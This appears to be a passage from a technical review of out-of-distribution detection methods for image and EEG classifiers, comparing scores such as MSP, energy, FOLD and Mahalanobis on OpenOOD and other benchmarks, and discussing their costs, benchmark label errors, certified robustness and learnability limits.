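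In a test on 310 samples, the system deferred 34.5% of them, including 72.5% of those it would have misclassified. The error rate on the rest was 6.9%, compared with 16.8% without deferral. By these figures, about 37 of the 107 deferred samples were errors, so a specialist would recheck roughly two correct answers for every mistake. The study's reliability score uses the geometry of the probability simplex, but it always rises with the top probability, so deferring samples with low scores is equivalent to applying Chow's rule to calibrated probabilities. Das and colleagues found similar gains with other calibration methods.

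*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a larger study with a similar trade-off. The study's system deferred the 30% of findings with the highest entropy, which reduced the balanced error rate by 25% to 36%. Balanced error gives equal weight to mistakes on images with and without a condition.

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested errors and unfamiliar inputs together. Their classifier labels two-second recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. To create OOD inputs, they resampled the test recordings from 100 to 200 measurements per second, a mismatch that can easily happen between hospitals or devices. Resampling causes covariate shift, so each altered recording still has a correct label.

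They used MSP to withhold answers with less than a 60% estimated chance of being right. To detect altered recordings, they used SITN, which trains a generative model to turn random noise into recordings. SITN then runs the model backwards on each new recording and flags the recording if the result does not look like random noise.

| Method | Coverage, familiar only | Accuracy, familiar only | Coverage, half altered | Accuracy, half altered |
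|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

MSP improved accuracy on familiar recordings but gave almost no protection against altered ones. Judging by the figures, it refused about 10% of the altered recordings and 12% of the familiar ones, even though the classifier was right on only about 55% of the altered ones. SITN refused more than 99% of the altered recordings but hardly improved accuracy on familiar ones. Using both methods kept accuracy at 84.1% in either case but meant deferring more than half of the mixed recordings.

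SITN easily detects a doubled sampling rate, with an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC was 0.754 when Bomatter and Gouk swapped two of the 19 channels, and 0.604 when they filtered out activity slower than two cycles per second. A system with the same thresholds would therefore accept many more recordings with these subtler changes.

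## Which methods do best when tested side by side, and what do they cost?

No detector performs best on every dataset. Detectors that leave the trained network unchanged improve only slightly on MSP for near OOD inputs, and usually more for far ones. Training on outlier data can help much more, but the benefit depends on how closely the outliers resemble the OOD inputs in the test. Results can depend more on the network than on the score used.

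### The OpenOOD protocol

Papers often test detectors on different networks and images, which makes their figures hard to compare. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, standardises both. Park and colleagues report using it with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset), averaging each result over three training runs. For ImageNet-1K, they use one published ResNet-50. The near OOD sets for ImageNet-1K are SSB-hard and NINCO, a hand-checked collection of difficult images. The far OOD sets are iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O, a varied selection from a large photograph collection.

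For the CIFAR tests, the protocol also drops 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that duplicate CIFAR images and 1,305 images from the far OOD sets that show CIFAR classes. Many detectors have adjustable settings, so the protocol reserves some familiar and some OOD images for tuning them. The reserved OOD images are 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR tests and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet tests.

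### Scores on an unchanged network

In June 2026, Park and colleagues compared their own detector, FOLD, with 13 older ones. They copied the older detectors' figures from the 2023 release of OpenOOD, so those rows cover the same networks as before. The table averages AUROC over the near and far test sets. AUROC is safer than FPR95 here because researchers define FPR95 in two opposite ways.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
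|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| OpenMax | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.764 | 0.795 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.811 | 0.797 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.554 | 0.742 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
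| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.750 | 0.817 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| FOLD | 0.906 | 0.934 | 0.807 | 0.826 | 0.784 | 0.906 |
| FOLD with ReAct | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.790 | 0.941 |

Relative Mahalanobis takes an input's distance to a class and subtracts its distance to a single distribution fitted to all classes together. ASH removes small feature values and simplifies the rest before scoring.

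On near OOD inputs, the best score's AUROC is about 0.03 higher than MSP's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, but only 0.01 higher on CIFAR-100. On far OOD inputs, the largest gains are 0.03 on CIFAR-10, 0.05 on CIFAR-100 and 0.11 on ImageNet-1K. These are averages, and results differ widely between test sets. On ImageNet-1K, ViM has an AUROC of 0.980 for textures but 0.655 for SSB-hard, where MSP reaches 0.721.

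FOLD comes from the curvature of the energy score. The matrix of second derivatives of log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of softmax probabilities. Multiplying by the last layer's weights on both sides gives the curvature with respect to the features, and adding up the diagonal gives

FOLD = Σₖ pₖ‖wₖ‖² − ‖Σₖ pₖwₖ‖²

This measures how widely the class weight vectors wₖ spread, weighted by the class probabilities pₖ. If the weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, it equals 1 − Σₖ pₖ². Probabilities of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) give 0.49, and (0.993, 0.007, 0.000) give 0.013. A higher value suggests an unfamiliar input.

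Before computing the probabilities, FOLD divides the feature vector h by ‖h‖^α, which acts like a different temperature for each input. Adding a constant to every logit does not change FOLD's score, so one of the strongest recent detectors does not use the overall logit level that energy recovers. Much of FOLD's advantage comes from rescaling the features. When Park and colleagues rescaled them for MSP too, its average AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.920 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.925 for FOLD, and from 0.874 to 0.883 on ImageNet-200, compared with 0.887 for FOLD.

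### A different network changes the ranking

ASH scores best in the table on far OOD inputs for ImageNet-1K, but this depends on the network. Park and colleagues also tested other networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table shows AUROC averaged over all five OOD sets.

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.816 | 0.881 | 0.798 |
| Energy | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.825 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.826 | 0.917 | 0.729 |
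| ASH | 0.887 | 0.782 | 0.830 |
| FOLD | 0.857 | 0.938 | 0.835 |

With RegNet, ASH is about 0.10 worse than MSP, and energy gains more over MSP than it does with ResNet-50.

A better classifier can improve detection more than a better detector can. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on each of eight ImageNet classifiers. With ResNet-50, even the best detector had an FPR95 of 59.4% on NINCO. With EVA-02, a larger model pretrained on more data, the figure was 16.9%.

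Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, studied why rankings change. They trained convolutional networks from scratch and fine-tuned vision transformers on four datasets, with three training methods, and compared 20 scores. They used measures based on the risk-coverage curve instead of AUROC, and grouped all the scores statistically indistinguishable from the best.

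For the convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near OOD inputs. Scores based on the geometry of the features did relatively better as the inputs became less familiar. For the transformers, most of the leading scores measured how badly the main directions of the training features reconstruct an input, as ViM's residual does. Simple softmax-based scores were best at predicting misclassifications for both kinds of network.

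These differences were related to neural collapse, in which each class's features gather tightly around their mean and the means line up with the class weights. Measurements of neural collapse correlated with the scores' rankings at 0.31 to 0.68. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used these measurements to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network. They fitted the predictor to one convolutional design and tested it on another, where it reduced the average loss in performance by 51% to 84% compared with the best single fixed score.

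That comparison favours the predictor, because a shortlist is judged by its best score, while a user would still have to choose one from the list. Using the predictor also requires knowing whether the OOD inputs will be near, intermediate or far. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer can learn something about which detector to use from the trained network.

### Training for classification and training for detection

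In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared cross-entropy with three other losses:

- Prototype loss pulls each image's features towards a learned point for its class.
- Triplet loss brings images of the same class closer together than images of different classes.
- Average precision loss trains each class's own images to rank above all the others.

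They used ResNet-18 and averaged five runs for each loss.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 accuracy | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 0.882 | 0.910 | 86.7% | 0.835 | 0.912 |
| Prototype | 95.1% | 0.879 | 0.913 | 86.1% | 0.808 | 0.897 |
| Average precision | 94.9% | 0.888 | 0.923 | 86.7% | 0.825 | 0.905 |
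| Triplet | 93.6% | 0.889 | 0.923 | 68.1% | 0.744 | 0.847 |

Triplet and average precision losses have a small advantage on CIFAR-10, but cross-entropy detects OOD inputs best on ImageNet-200. The triplet networks used distance to the nearest training example as their score, while the others used softmax confidence or entropy, so the results do not isolate the effect of the loss.

A training method's results can depend heavily on the score it is paired with. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) tested PFS, which moves the features of outliers into directions that do not affect the logits. On near OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, the network's AUROC was 0.938 with MSP but 0.144 with nearest neighbours. An AUROC of 0.144 means that outliers were usually closer to the training data than familiar test images were. Abrahao explains this result by proving that every outlier placed in those directions is equally far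 from all familiar features of a given length, but a constant large distance should make outliers easy to detect. Reversing the score would give 0.856, but a developer without OOD examples would not know to do that.

Outlier exposure has a milder version of the same conflict. In Abrahao's tests on CIFAR-10, it raised near OOD AUROC with MSP from 0.880 to 0.941, but lowered it with nearest neighbours from 0.906 to 0.889 and reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2%. Abrahao's method, GEODE, creates artificial outliers by shuffling features between images, and shortens their feature vectors according to how closely they match a known class. Alone, it reached 0.923 with energy. Combined with outlier exposure, it reached 0.950 with MSP and 0.948 with nearest neighbours, the best near OOD results for CIFAR-10 in these comparisons.

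On CIFAR-100, GEODE without outlier data had an AUROC of 0.819 with MSP, barely higher than the 0.817 of an ordinary network trained for equally long.

### Narrow training data

CIFAR and ImageNet contain many kinds of scenes and objects, but a hospital or factory may train a classifier on images that all come from one kind of camera. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight such datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images, food and rocks. The test inputs were new classes from the same domain and images from completely different domains.

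They argue that cross-entropy does not reward a network for keeping features that all the training images share. The staining of tissue samples, for example, may not help to distinguish one tissue from another. If the network discards this information, a photograph of a house number may produce features much like those of a tissue sample. To preserve more information, they use what they call teacher-guided training, in which the classifier learns to predict features from DINOv2, a model trained on a broad range of unlabelled images. They first remove from the DINOv2 features the directions that separate the known classes.

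The table shows average AUROCs for a ResNet-50.

| Score | Other domain, ordinary training | Other domain, with teacher | New class, ordinary training | New class, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.730 | 0.766 |
| Energy | 0.817 | 0.854 | 0.729 | 0.770 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.912 | 0.956 | 0.724 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.924 | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| ViM | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.737 | 0.780 |

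The Mahalanobis distance was one of the weakest scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, but here it was the best for images from other domains. For new classes in the same domain, all five scores were within 0.02 of each other after ordinary training. Teacher-guided training improved every average in the table and slightly raised average classification accuracy, although accuracy on yoga poses fell by 4.1 percentage points.

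The Mahalanobis distance, computed directly on DINOv2's features, had an AUROC of 0.996 for detecting images from other domains but only 0.623 for detecting new classes. Features that easily distinguish a satellite image from a tissue sample can do little to identify an unfamiliar tissue.

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested several methods on another narrow problem, classifying apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. Shah also trained some of the methods on 1,600 unrelated photographs as outliers. The OOD test images showed cars, textures and flowers.

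| Method | Outlier data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy, same network | No | 93.4% | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate sigmoids | No | 94.2% | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
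| Rejection class | Yes | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Energy without retraining scored almost the same as softmax in Shah's table, although Shah describes it as a meaningful improvement. Separate sigmoids, which used no outliers, did much better than both. The size of their gain on flowers is uncertain, because Shah gives softmax's AUROC as 0.415 in the table and 0.58 elsewhere. The two numbers add up to about one, as they would if one calculation had reversed the score. Even with the higher figure, sigmoids would be ahead by about 0.21.

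Shah treats the rejection class as an upper limit because it requires labelled outliers, but outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same outliers, so it had no extra information. Its training did differ, because it started from general ImageNet weights instead of the finished leaf classifier. Apple leaves are also easy to tell apart from most other subjects, and the test included no leaves from other plants and no new diseases. The near-perfect results may not carry over to OOD inputs that are more like the training images.

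The ordinary leaf classifier's features contained useful information that its softmax outputs did not show. Distances to the nearest training examples in that feature space gave an AUROC of 0.81 for flowers.

### What each method costs

The table below compares the methods' gains and drawbacks. The AUROC column gives the change from MSP. Values separated by a slash are for near and far OOD on ImageNet-1K. Asterisks mark results on textures from Shah's test, which is also the source of the accuracy changes in those rows. The ELogitNorm figures come from Ding and colleagues.

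| Method | AUROC change | Accuracy | Retraining | Outlier data | Stored training information | Extra run time | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | – | Same | No | No | None | None | Yes |
| OpenMax | −0.01 / +0.04 | Can change | No | For tuning | Class averages and distance curves | Small | Yes, including "unknown" |
| Energy | 0.00 / +0.04 | Same | No | No | None | Almost none | No |
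| Mahalanobis | −0.21 / −0.11 | Same | No | Sometimes, for tuning | Means and covariance | Mainly preparation | No |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.05 / +0.05 | Same | No | Sometimes, for tuning | All feature vectors | High | No |
| ViM | −0.04 / +0.07 | Same | No | Sometimes, for tuning | Main feature directions | Long preparation | No |
| FOLD | +0.02 / +0.05 | Same | No | For tuning | None | Almost none | No |
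| ELogitNorm | +0.01 / +0.08 | About the same | Yes | No | None | None | Yes, with the training divisor |
| Separate sigmoids | +0.07* | +0.8 points | Yes | No | None | None | One per class |
| Outlier exposure | +0.16* | +0.2 points | Yes | Yes | None | None | Yes |
| Energy fine-tuning | +0.17* | −1.1 points | Yes | Yes | None | Almost none | No |
| Rejection class | +0.23* | +1.0 point | Yes | Yes | None | None | Yes, including "none" |

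A "yes" in the last column means the method outputs numbers that a developer can calibrate on familiar data, though they may still be inaccurate for unfamiliar inputs. A method that outputs only a detection score can run alongside a calibrated softmax, which supplies the class probabilities.

Retraining also requires careful tuning. Shah found outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning sensitive to the learning rate. When it was too high, the outlier part of the loss dominated before the classifier had settled. A poor combination of settings for outlier exposure made the network give nearly uniform predictions for leaves as well as outliers.

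### Errors in the test images

Many OOD test sets contain photographs of known classes, so a detector that correctly accepts one is marked wrong. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured the effect on 11 older test sets for ImageNet by comparing each full set with a small sample that other researchers had checked by hand. With the best of 21 detectors for each set, average FPR95 fell from 22.6% on the full sets to 12.2% on the clean samples. For one set of animal and plant species, it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%. The clean samples have only about 150 to 380 images each, so the figures for single sets are rough.

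ImageNet's familiar images have the opposite problem, since some show none of the thousand classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues published a set of such images, Fi-ImageNet-1k, in September 2026. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which is labelled as an electric ray in ImageNet.

Annotators examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier project had been unable to assign to any class. For each image, they used a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar classes. They confirmed that 655 were OOD and found a known class in 962, but could not decide on the remaining 980, so even with these tools people often cannot tell whether a photograph is OOD for ImageNet.

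No detector did well on the 655 confirmed images. The lowest FPR95 for any combination of the eight classifiers and 21 detectors was 64.4%. With EVA-02, MSP accepted 70.5% of the images and the best detector accepted 65.0%. Sampling error is at most about 4 percentage points, which is too small to explain the poor results. But these images are unusually hard, because people had already mistaken them for known classes. The training images probably contain similar labelling errors, which would teach a network to accept some of these objects.

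Models that match images with text detected unknown objects better when given names for what those objects might be. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model to list 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, then measured the share of an image's total similarity that went to the known names. Across eight models, FPR95 averaged 58.6%, compared with 77.8% for the best scores that used only the known names. With the correct names of the unknown objects, the average fell to 13.8%, so the models could distinguish most of the objects when they had the right names to compare.

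Tuning can also make results look better than they would be in use. OpenOOD keeps tuning images separate from test images, but both can come from the same collection. For CIFAR, developers tune on some Tiny ImageNet classes and test on others. Park and colleagues also offer AutoFOLD, which chooses α without any OOD images. It hides the correct class's logit in familiar images and treats the result as a stand-in for an unfamiliar input. Choosing α this way lowered near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.807 to 0.749, well below the 0.803 of MSP, which needs no tuning. On ImageNet-1K, AUROC fell from 0.784 to 0.766.

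Outlier exposure results call for similar caution, because the CIFAR-10 benchmark seems to supply outliers that a developer could not always obtain. Abrahao found that these outliers were almost indistinguishable from the near OOD test images in feature space. Average feature length, as a percentage of that of the training images, was 83.3% for the outliers and 83.6% for the near OOD images. Average cosine similarity to the closest class was 0.714 for the outliers and 0.719 for the near OOD images. Training with only the 13,035 outliers most similar to the known classes gave an AUROC of 0.945, slightly better than the 0.941 from all 29,850. Abrahao concludes that outlier exposure works by adjusting the boundary around the known classes.

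### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues object that doubt about an input's label differs from doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. This objection applies no matter how well a detector does on a benchmark, and no score can use information that the network has discarded.

The single-domain results support this objection. Replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis distance helped with images from other domains but not with new classes, while changing what the network learned helped with both. The leaf experiment partly answers the objection, since an ordinary classifier can retain useful information that its training did not require. The objection is therefore stronger against scores that use only the logits than against those that use the features, especially if the network had broad pretraining.

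A detector also needs information about what else might appear. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' experiment, this came from a list of negative names, and the best list depended heavily on the test. A general dictionary gave an FPR95 of 1.2% for plants and 74.6% for Fi-ImageNet-1k, while the list of close relatives gave 40.4% and 58.6%.

### Inputs altered on purpose

The benchmarks above use images that nobody has altered to mislead a detector, and results are much worse when someone searches for misleading inputs. In tests by Tang and colleagues, for example, a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure still had a mean confidence of 0.91 on noise altered to mislead it. Energy and distance scores also depend on the network's response to each pixel, so their benchmark results don't guarantee that they would withstand such a search. An attacker could also alter a familiar input so that the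 detector rejects it.

Certified detectors guarantee a limit on confidence for every possible change to the input up to a given size. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) replace each pixel with an interval of possible values and calculate the resulting interval at each layer. These intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, so the network needs special training to keep the final limit useful. This training is difficult and reduces accuracy.

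In *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), the same three researchers apply the intervals only to a separate network that estimates the probability s that an input is familiar. They leave the main classifier free to use ordinary training and combine the two as in Meinke and Hein's earlier bound, with s in place of r/(r + 1):

pₖ = s qₖ + (1 − s)/K

where qₖ is the classifier's softmax output. If the calculation shows that s cannot exceed 0.3 anywhere within the permitted changes, then with ten classes no probability can exceed 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37. This largely preserves accuracy, but the guarantee is useful only when the second network can tell that the input is unfamiliar.

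The earlier bound can reduce accuracy far more. In Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, the version without outlier data more than doubled the test error.

### When detection cannot be learned

Some OOD detection problems have no general solution, however good the network or score. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call a problem learnable if an algorithm trained only on labelled familiar examples approaches the lowest error possible for its family of classifiers as the training set grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration.

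An algorithm cannot be guaranteed to get close to the minimum error rate if the two distributions overlap, the share of OOD inputs is unknown, and the family of classifiers it chooses from contains both one that makes no errors on familiar inputs and one that rejects all OOD inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs between 1 and 3, so that they overlap only between 1 and 2. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting everything in the overlap as familiar gives an error rate of 5%, and rejecting it gives 45%. If 90% are OOD, the two error rates are reversed. The training data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm has no basis for choosing between the two rules. Even accepting a random half of the inputs in the overlap gives an error rate of 25% in both cases, 20 percentage points above the minimum.

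Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for cases where the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. It applies when the algorithm must handle every such pair of distributions, the family of accept-or-reject rules has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how complex its rules can be), and there is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept. A neural network of fixed size typically has a finite VC dimension, so its rules are too simple to fit every possible arrangement of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, however much familiar data it is trained on.

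Detection can be learnable under narrower conditions, such as when the set of possible inputs is finite, in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap, and the family of classifiers can represent essentially every way of labelling the inputs. This case offers little practical help with digital images because, although they form a finite set, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of CIFAR's size. Fang and colleagues also show that detection can be learnable under certain restrictions on which distributions can occur. A detector can therefore succeed on a particular benchmark without contradicting the impossibility theorems, but its success does not extend to every kind of unfamiliar input.
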